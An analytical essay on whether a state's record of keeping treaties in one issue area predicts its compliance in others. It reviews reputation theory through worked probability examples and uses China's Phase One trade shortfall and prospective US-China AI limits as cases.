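# Whether a State's Compliance Record Predicts Its Compliance in Other Issue Areas

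## What a compliance record is and what it might predict

Governments negotiating an international agreement commonly ask how well the other side has kept earlier ones. Those earlier agreements often dealt with a different subject. For example, a legislator who distrusts an arms treaty may cite a broken trade deal. International relations scholars disagree about whether a state's compliance in one area predicts its compliance in another. Some hold that any breach lowers a state's expected reliability in all areas, while others think a state has separate reputations for different kinds of agreement.

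Suppose that American officials are weighing an agreement with China to limit advanced AI. They know China's record under the Phase One agreement, a trade deal of January 2020. China promised to buy, over two years, at least $200 billion more in American goods and services than a baseline set by its 2017 purchases. *Section 301 and China* (Congressional Research Service 2026) reports that China met about 57 percent of its commitment. *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, by the economist Chad Bown (2022), reports the same percentage but gives a harsher summary in its title. Both descriptions are accurate because the 57 percent includes baseline purchases. China had promised to buy $502.4 billion in total but bought $288.8 billion, which was $13.6 billion less than the baseline alone.

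The officials must decide what China's missed purchase targets imply about a promise to limit AI. They might infer that China breaks its promises in general, or only that it breaks promises to buy things, or that any country would miss such targets during a pandemic. Chinese officials face the same question about the American record.

### Compliance, reputation and credibility

Compliance is behaviour that meets the obligations of an agreement, for whatever reason, so a state complies even if it would have behaved the same way without the agreement. An agreement can fail even when states comply with it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the whaling convention, whose parties kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. An issue area is a subject of agreement, such as trade, arms control, territory, human rights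 or the environment. A state's compliance record is its history of kept and broken commitments, as far as others can observe it.

Reputation and credibility are beliefs that others hold about a state. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, treat a state's reputation for reliability as a summary of what others currently believe about how reliably it will keep its commitments. Credibility is narrower, and refers to how likely others think a state is to carry out one particular promise or threat. A good reputation may help make a promise credible, but there are other ways to do so. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the research, describes two of them. A government can take on a burden at the start, such as a hard fight over ratification, that an insincere government would not think worth the trouble. Or it can expose itself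 to consequences if it cheats, for instance by submitting to arbitration. One theory holds that credibility depends on present power and interests and not on past conduct at all.

A reputation for resolve, unlike one for reliability, is a belief about a state's willingness to risk war for its aims, judged from its past conduct. A government that breaks an arms treaty and mobilises its army may look more resolute but less reliable. This distinction matters because much of the best-known research on reputation measures only resolve. Judith Kelley suggests in *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* that this is because the study of reputation developed during the Cold War, together with the study of deterrence. Even if leaders in some crisis ignored an adversary's past retreats, they might not ignore its past treaty breaches. An AI agreement would involve both beliefs. Each party would have to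 expect the other to stay within the limits, and each would be safer if the other expected it to respond forcefully to cheating.

Downs and Jones observe that international legal theorists also use "reputation" in a third sense, to mean the extent to which others consider a state an honourable member of the international community. They add that no one has produced a theory linking this standing to reliability. Kelley prefers the broader sense. She describes reputation as the distance on a scale between a state's behaviour and an internationally accepted ideal, with a smaller gap meaning a better reputation. The state's own citizens may hold a different ideal, so conduct that loses a government respect abroad can win it respect at home.

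Kelley's examples usually involve complaints about a government's conduct, not about a broken promise. Kazakhstan's government paid little attention to human trafficking until 2001, when an American report gave it a bad grade and senior officials grew alarmed. When Robert Mugabe's government razed slums in Zimbabwe in 2005, his reputation suffered well beyond housing or even human rights. A government's standing may well spread across issue areas more easily than a reputation for reliability does, since people infer a general character from the act. But standing is weak evidence of whether a government will comply with treaties, because other states can despise a government that fully complies with its arms agreements.

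### Three separate questions

Saying that a state's breach matters can mean that it predicts what the state will do later, that other governments or their publics treat it as predictive, or that they punish it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people who argue about a state's record often switch between them. Observers may read a great deal into a breach that predicts nothing, and a government may punish a breach that it does not expect to recur, simply to retaliate or to warn others.

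Downs and Jones distinguish retaliation, by the injured state or the organisation that manages the agreement, from the losses that follow when states in general come to see the offender as less reliable. Publicising breaches to the rest of the world might improve compliance if states fear for their reputations, but it will not if they keep agreements because they fear the victim's retaliation.

A general loss of trust in a state can look like a linkage penalty, which is punishment in one area for a breach in another, meant to coerce and not to guard against further breaches. Chayes and Chayes expected that a Soviet breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, would have set off "a hostile reaction across the board". Americans could have reacted this way because they no longer believed Soviet promises on any subject, but the reaction could equally have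 been a linkage penalty.

For Phase One, the answers differ. In October 2025 the Office of the United States Trade Representative opened an investigation of China's performance under Section 301, a law that allows the government to answer unfair trade practices with tariffs (USTR 2025). *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* refers to China's "apparent failure to comply". So the United States had at least begun to punish China. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Energy had been the weakest of the four main categories in Phase One. By Bown's figures, China bought only 37 percent of the energy it had promised to buy.

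The same administration opened a case over one purchase pledge and accepted another much like it. American officials may have accepted the second without expecting the coal to be delivered, since a pledge of this kind is easy to accept and makes a good announcement. Nobody can know whether the old shortfall predicts a new one until the deliveries fall due.

### Why a record is hard to read

Even a simple tally of kept and broken promises is hard to make. The lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all their obligations almost all of the time, and others have repeated the line since. Chayes and Chayes remark that, as far as they know, nobody has supplied evidence for it, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but by their account it continuously respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Anyone making the tally would have to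 decide how many respected borders offset an invasion. Chayes and Chayes adopt a general propensity to comply as a working assumption and say that they cannot verify it.

Ambiguous terms can make compliance hard to judge within a single treaty. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union placed some Pechora-type radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and whether that counted as the periphery was debatable. The United States did not object, and some observers thought that its silence encouraged the Soviet decision to build another radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Of the many arms control violations that the United States alleged each year, Chayes and Chayes regard only Krasnoyarsk as beyond dispute.

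It was also unclear whether some American conduct complied. The United States covered missile silos with opaque shelters while modifying them, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment. It also judged its own tests of space-based missile defences against classified rules that Soviet lawyers had not seen. China and the United States disagree about whether the Phase One trade deal was breached at all. *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal* (Wang, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily, quotes the Chinese Commerce Ministry telling Washington to "not shift blame".

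A state may also lack the capacity to do what it promised. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as Chayes and Chayes point out. But a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions must pass laws, pay for enforcement and change what power companies and drivers do. That takes time, so a count of shortfalls made early in a treaty's life will include some that mean rather little.

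Phase One ran into troubles of this sort in both countries. Travel made up more than half of American services exports to China before 2019, and the pandemic cut it by 90 percent in 2020. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had already hurt aircraft sales. Bown also cites a report that the American energy industry warned the Trump administration in January 2020 that it lacked the capacity to meet the targets. But the Congressional Research Service attributes part of the shortfall to Chinese policy, namely China's efforts to diversify its suppliers of food and energy. To infer China's intentions from the shortfall, a reader would need to know how much of it resulted from that policy, which the headline figure of 57 percent doesn't show.

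Ambiguity and incapacity can make a state look less trustworthy than it is, while concealment can make it look more trustworthy. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and immediately began a massive secret weapons programme. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites this history to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign no formal limits where cheating is hard to detect. While the Soviet programme stayed hidden, it could not count against Moscow in anyone's assessment. Where verification is poor, an observer therefore cannot tell from a clean record alone whether a state complied or hid its violations.

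A state may have a good compliance record because its promises were easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding did any harm. She hears about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost three quarters of their rehearsals, as in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. States choose their treaties in much the same way, which also complicates any statistical comparison of their records. Many treaties require only small departures from what the parties would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation.

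They show why depth matters by modeling two states that would each impose a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Each gains by cheating until the other retaliates, and as the treaty cuts tariffs further, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. A cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Even with permanent retaliation, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs and discount rate. More generally, a state can comply perfectly with a series of shallow treaties and still give others little idea of how it would behave under a deep one.

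A serious AI commitment would be deep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research and cap the FLOP, or number of arithmetic operations, used in a training run. Because the parties do not trust one another, inspectors would verify the caps by tracking AI chips. Each government would have to hold back its own developers in a field where it wants to lead, and accept enough scrutiny to satisfy its rival. The two governments have so far agreed to much less, and to nothing that would require either to stop a training run. In September 2026 they settled on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue, while Trump said, as CBS News reported, that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". The dialogue's aims, according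 to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, include sharing best practices for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this.

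## When a breach in one area is informative about another

A breach on one subject is evidence about a state's conduct on another only if the two share a cause. That cause might be a lasting trait of the state, such as its government's tendency to take promises lightly, or an outside pressure, such as a recession or a war, that makes compliance harder in several areas at once. Scholars who disagree about how far a bad reputation spreads mostly disagree about how common such causes are and how well outsiders can recognise them.

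### A single reputation

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that governments keep agreements partly because they fear retaliation and partly to maintain their reputations. Abram and Antonia Chayes later wrote that when a member of an international organisation breaks a commitment, it compromises its reputation as a reliable partner and may lose some of the organisation's other benefits. Downs and Jones quote both as examples of what they call the traditional theory, in which each state has a single reputation and so has a reason to keep even promises it would rather break.

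Among international lawyers, Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, starts from a simple model of this kind. A state that violates a commitment signals that it is willing to ignore international law, so its promises become less credible and it gets less in return for them. He thinks the damage varies by area, and in a later book he compares reputation to ripples on a lake, which are highest at the point of impact and weaken further out. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, a critical review of that book, reports why Guzman expects at least some damage in other areas. A breach is evidence of how a state weighs the future against the present, and this weighing affects its conduct on every subject.

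Downs and Jones found no detailed justification of the single-reputation view in the literature, so they supplied two possible ones. The first is national character. If a state has a general propensity to comply, rooted perhaps in its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position, then a breach in any area is new evidence about that propensity. They object that a fixed character fits poorly with the claim, often made by supporters of the single-reputation view, that states make a calculated decision to build good reputations. They also point out that a state's compliance rate can differ widely between areas, and even between treaties in one area. This variation is hard to explain by character, since we expect an honest person to be about equally honest in all her dealings.

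A breach in one area might also be informative about another if states keep their promises as a grand strategy, because they have concluded that a good reputation benefits them. But a strategic state, unlike one with a fixed character, could have reasons to be more reliable in some areas than in others. Other governments would notice and adjust area by area, so the state would have several reputations whether it wanted them or not. It is also unclear why a state would choose a strategy that includes some breaches if every breach were as damaging as the traditional theory supposes.

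### Costs that rise and fall

Downs and Jones base their own account on the observation that the burden of keeping an agreement changes over time. A state complies as long as the agreement's value to it outweighs that burden. The less it values the agreement, the smaller the increase in burden needed to cause a breach. So even a state whose character and aims stay the same will break its minor agreements more often than its major ones.

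The factors that make compliance harder also differ from treaty to treaty. Chayes and Chayes had traced most violations to ambiguous terms, limited capacity, and unforeseen social or economic changes. Downs and Jones reply, in effect, that each of these is largely specific to the agreement. The convention on trade in endangered species is far more burdensome for the United States, with its long borders and heavy traffic, than for Switzerland. A mild recession may affect a government's loan repayments, its human rights commitments and its compliance with a pesticide agreement differently.

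In principle, states could prevent nearly all such breaches by agreeing to abandon a treaty permanently after the first one. Treaties almost never include this threat. One explanation is that nobody would believe it, since after some years without the treaty the violator could point out that everyone, including the injured parties, would gain by restoring it. Downs and Jones prefer the explanation that governments are better off with a treaty that lets them default occasionally and face only a moderate penalty. Many members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), did not want strict enforcement because they knew that high unemployment might one day make temporary protection politically attractive to them too. Where the parties have allowed for occasional breaches, a single breach is roughly what they expected when they signed.

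When a state breaks an agreement, others should revise their expectations only for agreements that become more or less burdensome for the same or similar reasons and that matter no more to the state than the one it broke.

Downs and Jones illustrate this with a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then fails to build a website. A neighbour who has found him reliable since childhood concludes that he overrates his programming. She would not let him tutor her daughter in the subject, but she still trusts him to look after her house and pets while she is abroad. If he had only just moved in, she might decide that he is untrustworthy and cancel the house-sitting as well. Similarly, new states and new regimes do not yet have a separate record in each issue area. Others therefore infer more from each of their acts, which gives them more reason to behave well for a while.

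Their best-known example is the United States, which was behind on its UN dues but paid its NATO bills. Officials in the UN Secretary-General's office and at NATO knew about each other's experience, but each group planned around its own. Both commitments are financial promises by the same government to an international organisation, so a classification by subject would put them together. They differ mainly in how much the United States values each organisation. A state may therefore have different reputations within a single issue area as well as across issue areas.

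Downs and Jones also use the value of a commitment to interpret an episode in Haiti, where a small number of security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission. An American policy maker reportedly called this a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that anyone felt the need to call Germany to say that the United States would still defend it, because German officials would never have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally. A small state that believes it matters no more to Washington than Haiti does has more reason to worry. On this account, small states have the most to learn from how a partner treats others.

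Guzman draws a different lesson from segmentation. Suppose that the United States wants many more trade agreements but few environmental ones, and that only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade. Each trade breach then does more damage than it would to a single reputation based on all its conduct, so the United States has a stronger incentive to comply in trade and a weaker one in environmental matters. A good record may therefore show only where a state has chosen to invest in its reputation. In this case, a partner who relied on the American trade record to judge an American environmental promise would be mistaken.

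Even when reputations are segmented, a breach in one area can have implications for others. Downs and Jones suggest that trade and security are the most "central" areas, meaning that shocks there have the widest effects. A recession that leads a state to break trade agreements can also reduce its compliance in other areas, and a major security shock is likely to affect its trade and human rights agreements. Breaches of environmental and human rights treaties seemed to them to have narrower implications, at least when they were writing. They offer no data for this ranking and say that little is known about how costs in different areas are correlated.

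A breach is most informative when foreign governments cannot otherwise observe its cause. They can usually see a recession for themselves. If they already expect it to strain the state's other agreements, a trade breach caused by the recession adds only what they did not know, such as how quickly the government gives way under pressure.

### Loss of trust and linkage penalties

States sometimes punish a breach in one area with measures in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement with the United Nations on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones regard most such cases as linkage penalties rather than evidence that a state has a single reputation. The sanctioning governments wanted to coerce Iraq, and states had also used sanctions against South Africa under apartheid, in a dispute that was not about a treaty.

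Where punishing states reduce cooperation can show whether they have lost trust in the violator or want to coerce it. A state that has lost trust will cut back where it would suffer most from another breach, while a state that wants to coerce will cut back where the violator would suffer most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO because of its human rights record. It did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states made no threats at all. This pattern fits a government using whatever leverage it has better than one that has lost trust in China's promises.

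The test works less well when a government would protect itself in the same area where it would hurt the violator. A government that restricts exports of a sensitive technology after an arms breach may be protecting itself, hurting the violator, or both, and its officials may disagree about which.

A government can also lose trust in a state without reducing its cooperation with it. Brewster gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. She did not expect members that met their targets to exclude members that missed them, because a climate agreement needs wide participation and exclusion would do more harm than the original breach. The members might even offer the violator aid or easier terms. Continued cooperation in such areas therefore does not show that a state has kept its reputation.

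### When the cause is a trait of the state

An example with invented numbers shows how much a lasting trait could matter. Suppose 30 percent of states are unreliable, the rest are reliable, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. An unreliable state breaks a trade pact with probability 0.5 and an arms pact with probability 0.3. A reliable state breaks them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.05. Before learning how a particular state has behaved, an outsider should put the chance that it breaks an arms pact at 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 12.5 percent.

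Now the state breaks its trade pact. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the state is unreliable. If *p* is the earlier probability, *u* the chance that an unreliable state breaks the pact and *r* the chance that a reliable one does, then:

P(unreliable, given the breach) = *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*r*) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14) ≈ 0.52

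The expected chance of an arms breach becomes 0.52 × 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.05, or about 18 percent. But in a recession severe enough to make both types break the trade pact equally often, *u* equals *r*, and a trade breach doesn't change the expected chance of an arms breach.

| What outsiders observe | Chance that the state is unreliable | Expected chance of an arms breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 12.5% |
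| It breaks the trade pact in ordinary conditions | 52% | 18% |
| It keeps the trade pact in ordinary conditions | 21% | 10% |
| It breaks the trade pact in a recession that affects both types equally | 30% | 12.5% |

Even in ordinary conditions, the trade breach raises the expected chance of an arms breach by only five or six percentage points, although it makes the state more likely than not to be unreliable. The increase equals the change in the probability that the state is unreliable (here about 0.22) multiplied by the gap between the two types' arms breach rates (here 0.25). If both types were equally likely to breach an arms pact, the trade breach would not change the expected chance of an arms breach, however much it revealed about the state's type.

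Guzman reaches the recession result by another route. In his model, others expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as the burden of complying is no greater than some level X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a lower level, Y. If the burden is above X, everyone expects either kind of state to breach, so a breach does no reputational harm. This would apply to a state that neglects an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its inspectors. If the burden is below Y, everyone expects either kind of state to comply, so compliance earns no credit. Nobody would think better of Iceland, for example, for keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho. Conduct distinguishes the two kinds of state only when the burden is between Y and X, so a person reading a compliance record should give most weight to promises that were hard to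 keep but not impossibly hard.

The illustration also weakens one of the arguments against national character. In it, reliability is a single lasting trait, but reliable states still break trade pacts four times as often as arms pacts. A common trait would produce uneven compliance rates if some promises are harder to keep than others. So Downs and Jones are right that observers should not expect uniform behaviour, but they cannot infer from uneven behaviour that no common trait exists. To show that, they would have to check whether states that break one kind of agreement unusually often also break the other unusually often.

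A trait can also make a breach in one area a sign of better compliance in another. Brewster imagines that voters elect a Green Party, which is likelier than its predecessor to keep environmental treaties but less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. The new government has different goals but may respect law as much as the last one did. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 percent of governments are green. Green governments break trade pacts with probability 0.5 and environmental pacts with probability 0.05, while other governments break them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. The expected chance of an environmental breach is 22.5 percent at first, and it falls to about 17 percent after a trade breach. This fall is a problem even for the modest claim that a breach must lower a state's reliability a little everywhere.

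### When the cause is a lasting cost

A breach can also be informative without revealing anything about the state's character, because the pressure that caused it may persist and affect other agreements. This is closer to Downs and Jones's view. Another example with invented numbers shows how their condition about value works.

Suppose that complying with either of two treaties places the same lasting burden on a state. Outsiders cannot observe this burden and know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. One treaty is worth 2 to the state and the other is worth 6, and the state breaks a treaty when the burden exceeds the treaty's value. To outsiders, the chance at the start that the state will break the less valuable treaty is 80 percent, and the chance that it will break the more valuable one is 40 percent.

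If the state breaks the lesser treaty, outsiders learn that the cost is above 2. Half of the range between 2 and 10 lies above 6, so the chance that the state will break the greater treaty rises from 40 to 50 percent. If the state breaks the greater treaty first, the cost must be above 6, so it is certain to break the lesser one too.

The asymmetry runs in the direction Downs and Jones describe, but the condition about value is a matter of degree. A breach of a minor agreement is some evidence that a state will breach a major one, but the evidence weakens as the gap in value grows. If the greater treaty were worth 9, a breach of the lesser treaty would raise the chance of a breach of the greater one only from 10 to 12.5 percent. If the greater treaty were worth more than 10, nothing the state did under the lesser treaty would cast doubt on its compliance with the greater one. Haiti and Germany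 are presumably a case of this kind. That makes the example persuasive, but it also means the example doesn't show what to infer when the two agreements are closer in value.

Their condition holds strictly if shocks are transient and observers already know how large they tend to be. Observers who see a state break the lesser treaty then learn only that the cost was above 2 this year. Next year's cost is a new draw, so the chance of breaking the greater treaty is still 40 percent. But observers would then also learn nothing from a breach of the greater treaty about next year's conduct under the lesser one. A reputation can form only if observers are unsure about something that lasts. If that lasting factor affects both treaties, a breach of the lesser one will be at least weakly informative about the greater one.

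China's Phase One shortfall probably had both temporary and lasting causes. The pandemic's effect on travel was temporary, while the effort to diversify suppliers of food and energy looks lasting, but neither obviously changes how much China would lose by limiting AI. Limited administrative capacity is another lasting obstacle, and it affects compliance with many treaties. Downs and Jones (2004), in *Reputation, compliance and development*, note that developing states generally have poorer compliance records and that these may worsen if agreements multiply faster than economies improve. A developing country's failure under one regulatory treaty is therefore a fair reason to expect trouble under another, but weak evidence that it would break a ban that takes no administration to observe.

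Kept promises are informative too. If the state in the illustration keeps the lesser treaty, its cost must be 2 or below, and outsiders can be sure that it will keep the greater one as long as the cost stays the same. If it keeps the greater treaty, the chance that it will break the lesser one falls only from 80 to 67 percent. So it would make sense to test a partner with a small agreement before signing a large one, as Downs and Jones expect governments to do with new states. But the result is reassuring only if the state did not notice the test. Downs and Jones also describe Joel Sobel's models, in which a player keeps its word while the stakes are low to build trust that it can exploit when the stakes are high.

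### When the government changes

Both illustrations treat the state as one continuous actor. Brewster objects that governments decide whether to comply and bear only part of the resulting harm to the state when they breach. A government with two years left in office has little reason to care whether a breach will keep its successors from obtaining agreements in ten years. An elected leader may value the country's reputation more just after an election than just before the next one. A dictator may care about it a great deal when secure but hardly at all when facing an uprising. Parties outlast their leaders, but they too must win the next election. If she is right, a state's record partly reflects how secure its governments felt, and a breach late in an insecure government's term is weak evidence about whether the next government will comply.

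Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, makes the related point that reputation's deterrent effect depends on how much the people in office care about possibly being excluded from later agreements. That argument concerns why governments comply, but what outsiders should infer when a government leaves office depends on what they think caused the breach.

Brewster considers the treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the American reputation for complying with international law. If the cause was what the Bush administration considered acceptable, a new administration could repair the damage fairly easily. Repair would take longer if the cause was what American voters will support. If the cause was the wide discretion that the constitution leaves to the president, especially in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change or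 a long run of restrained presidents. In this last case the reputation belongs to the state itself. Brewster notes that it then has the least influence on a government's behaviour, because nothing the government does will change it soon. A reputation can therefore be a good predictor of compliance even when it does little to deter violations.

Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that foreigners find another country's domestic politics hard to read, so they will rarely revise their view of a state merely because its government has changed, and will wait for new evidence of compliance. He adds that in the states the West regarded as most threatening when he wrote, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, the real decision makers had stayed much the same for years. This second point is a stronger reply for those states than for democracies, where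 a change of government is a public event. But a partner can still learn something lasting from a democracy's reversals, because a country whose successive governments cancel one another's agreements may be hard to rely on whoever is in office.

### General reputations in sovereign debt

To explain why governments repay foreign loans, economists have modelled how reputation spreads between issue areas in more detail than lawyers or political scientists have. The usual explanation was that a government that defaults will be unable to borrow again. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed that this threat is not enough to make a government repay if it can still save abroad at the market rate after defaulting. It can save the money it owes and pay for later investments out of the savings.

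Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, respond that this result assumes a "partial" reputation, which a default damages only among lenders. In their model the reputation is "general". A government may be normal, and weigh gains against losses, or honest, and suffer a large loss from breaking any contract. Outsiders cannot tell which it is. The government borrows from bankers and also depends on workers, who put in effort before it pays them. (The workers can also stand for foreign companies that drill oil wells and trust the government not to tax away the proceeds.) An honest government never breaks a contract, so a single default to either group proves that the government is not honest. After that, the bankers stop lending and the workers stop working.

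Spillover alone does not make repayment worthwhile. When Cole and Kehoe first add a second group of bankers, a default on one loan ruins the government's reputation with both groups, but the model supports no more debt than before. The normal government defaults on both loans at once, which doubles the gain as well as the loss. Adding the workers changes this, because the government's relationship with them is valuable in every period. If the government is patient enough, it would lose more with the workers than it would save by not repaying the bankers. It then behaves as though it could bind itself to repay, until a fixed number of periods before the end of the game. This holds even if outsiders think the government is very unlikely to be honest, provided the game is long enough. Cole and Kehoe show that a mutual defence pact could take the workers' place.

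The spillover follows from the assumption that the honest type of government dislikes breaking any contract. If the possible types included only a government that was scrupulous about debts and careless about wages, a broken wage contract would not alarm a banker. Cole and Kehoe accept that some kinds of uncertainty about governments would produce no spillover, but they answer that one possible type with a strong aversion to breaking both contracts is enough to support lending, whatever other types exist. This is a fair defence of their explanation of debt, but it does not establish that outsiders believe a government could have such an aversion across areas as distant as loans and arms control.

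The model also implies that a clean record may not be evidence of good character. Each time the government honours its contracts, outsiders revise the probability *p* that it is honest to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)σ), where σ is the chance that a normal government would have honoured them. For most of the game a normal government is certain to comply, so σ is 1 and the probability does not change. Years of perfect compliance therefore show that the arrangement gives the government good reasons to comply, but not how it will behave when those reasons disappear.

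Cole and Kehoe give an example from outside the model, Peru after Alan García became president in 1985. He limited payments on the foreign debt to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he announced a plan to nationalise the banks and insurance companies. Cole and Kehoe interpret the capital flight as a loss of confidence in his respect for property in general. But foreign loans, oil contracts and bank assets are all property that a government short of money is tempted to take, so compliance is difficult for similar reasons in all three areas. The case is equally consistent with a segmented reputation in which one segment covers all three. Investors may also have been leaving because the economy was in trouble.

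### Breaches of security agreements

Most of these authors measure the consequences of a breach by the later agreements that it puts at risk. Blandford argues that when a state violates a security agreement, the main consequence is that other states see it as a threat and respond. Governments cannot observe one another's intentions, so a treaty gives them a shared line (what game theorists call a focal point) between acceptable and threatening conduct. The others have agreed to tolerate arming within the treaty's limits, so a state that exceeds them shows that it will not accept restraints it once accepted. Everyone can see the breach at the same time, which makes it easier for them to respond together. They may form alliances against the violator, increase their own armaments, or withhold informal cooperation such as votes at the United Nations, overflight rights and voluntary economic measures.

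By the test for linkage penalties, alliances and rearmament seem to reflect a genuine loss of trust, since states adopt them to protect themselves where they fear harm. The informal cooperation these states withhold can be economic, so the effects of a security breach may spread beyond security. This gives some support to Downs and Jones's view that security is a central area, though for a different reason. They think shocks to security make other agreements more burdensome, whereas Blandford thinks the breach itself changes how others see the state's intentions.

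The belief Blandford describes, however, is that the state is dangerous, not that it is unreliable. A government might arm against a rival and still expect it to pay its debts. The effect of a breach is also hard to separate from the effect of the conduct itself. He grants that arming or using force is somewhat threatening even when lawful, and claims only that illegality adds to the threat. He thinks, for example, that the Soviet violation of the Allies' wartime agreements helped to cement the Western alliance. But Western governments could also see the Soviet army in eastern Europe, and they might have formed much the same alliance if there had been no agreements to violate.

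Blandford agrees that a breach with a clearly situational cause should not change expectations about compliance in other areas. His example, taken from Brewster, is a recession, which may push a state to violate trade agreements but probably does not make it more likely to abandon a military alliance or an environmental treaty. This conflicts with the suggestion that trade is central because recessions affect compliance in other areas. Both claims could be true of different treaties, since a recession is more likely to disrupt a promise that requires public spending than a promise to refrain from something.

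### How much observers would need to know

To keep a state's reputations properly separate, other governments would have to track how reliably it keeps each agreement, estimate how much it values each one, and judge which ones are burdensome for the same reason. Downs and Jones admit that this requires a lot of information, and that governments may draw coarser distinctions than would be efficient. Many treaties have very poor compliance data, which the states often supply themselves.

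Blandford adds a psychological reason to expect coarse judgements. He draws on Jonathan Mercer, a political scientist who argues that people tend to explain an adversary's unwelcome acts by its character and its welcome acts by the situation. Even a government with a good situational excuse for a breach should therefore expect rivals to think worse of it. Institutional investors can consult financial data and spread their risks, he argues, but a state that misjudges a security threat may not get a second chance. If he is right, the single-reputation view could accurately describe how governments react to a breach and still poorly predict what the offending state will do next.

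Some spillover is reasonable, though, when observers do not know why a breach occurred. In the example of the trade and arms pacts, suppose outsiders think that ordinary conditions were as likely as a recession that gave both types of state an even chance of breaking the trade pact. A breach then raises their estimate of an arms breach from 12.5 to about 14.5 percent. The estimate would rise to 18 percent if they knew conditions were ordinary, and would not change if they knew there was a recession. The less they know about the cause, the more their judgement will resemble a weak general reputation, even if they accept everything that Downs and Jones say. A state therefore has an interest in proving a good excuse if it has one, and in keeping the cause unclear if it does not.

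Brewster also objects that reputation can explain any outcome after the fact. When the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of WTO law, an analyst using Guzman's theory could have said either that the United States had shown a general disregard for its agreements or that it had damaged its reputation only for trade promises in politically sensitive industries such as steel, agriculture and textiles. She directs this objection at the idea of a broad reputation, but it applies to segmentation too. If an analyst sees other governments react to a breach and then decides that the two agreements must have shared a source of cost, the theory will never be wrong. To test it, researchers would have to say which agreements share a source of cost, and how much the state values each, before they look at how anyone responded.

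## Whether states that comply in one area comply in others

The direct way to answer this question is to compare the same governments' records across several kinds of agreement, but the main statistical studies of compliance each follow only one kind. Most of this work concerns alliances, according to the conference paper *Previous commitments & future promises*. Simmons's 2010 review of the field covers security, trade, the environment and human rights separately.

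Some research compares compliance with several agreements or sets of rules, but only within a single issue area. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, describes a comparison by Edith Weiss and Harold Jacobson of nine countries under five environmental accords. Simmons's review covers work by James Morrow, who compared compliance with eight parts of the laws of war, including the rules on prisoners, chemical weapons and conduct at sea, and found the treatment of civilians especially bad. Morrow's result may only mean that some rules are harder to keep in wartime than others. To compare the armies themselves, one would need to know whether those that treated prisoners worse than most also killed more civilians than most.

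### What a direct test would need

To compare compliance across areas, researchers would need a list of breaches by the same states over the same years in each area, and they could not rely on the states' own reports to compile it. Simmons calls compiling a convincing dataset on compliance with trade law "a mind-boggling endeavor", partly because governments apply trade policies to thousands of products. By one count she cites, governments comply with about 90 percent of the WTO's panel decisions, but that count covers only disputes that a government brought to the WTO.

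The researchers would also have to estimate how often a typical state in the same circumstances would have broken each agreement, and count only a state's deviation from that estimate. Otherwise any country in a long recession would look unreliable in every area. They could then test whether a state's deviation in trade up to a given year helps predict its deviation in arms control afterwards, beyond what its arms control record already shows. Negotiators need to know what the trade record adds because most of their partners already have some record in the area under discussion.

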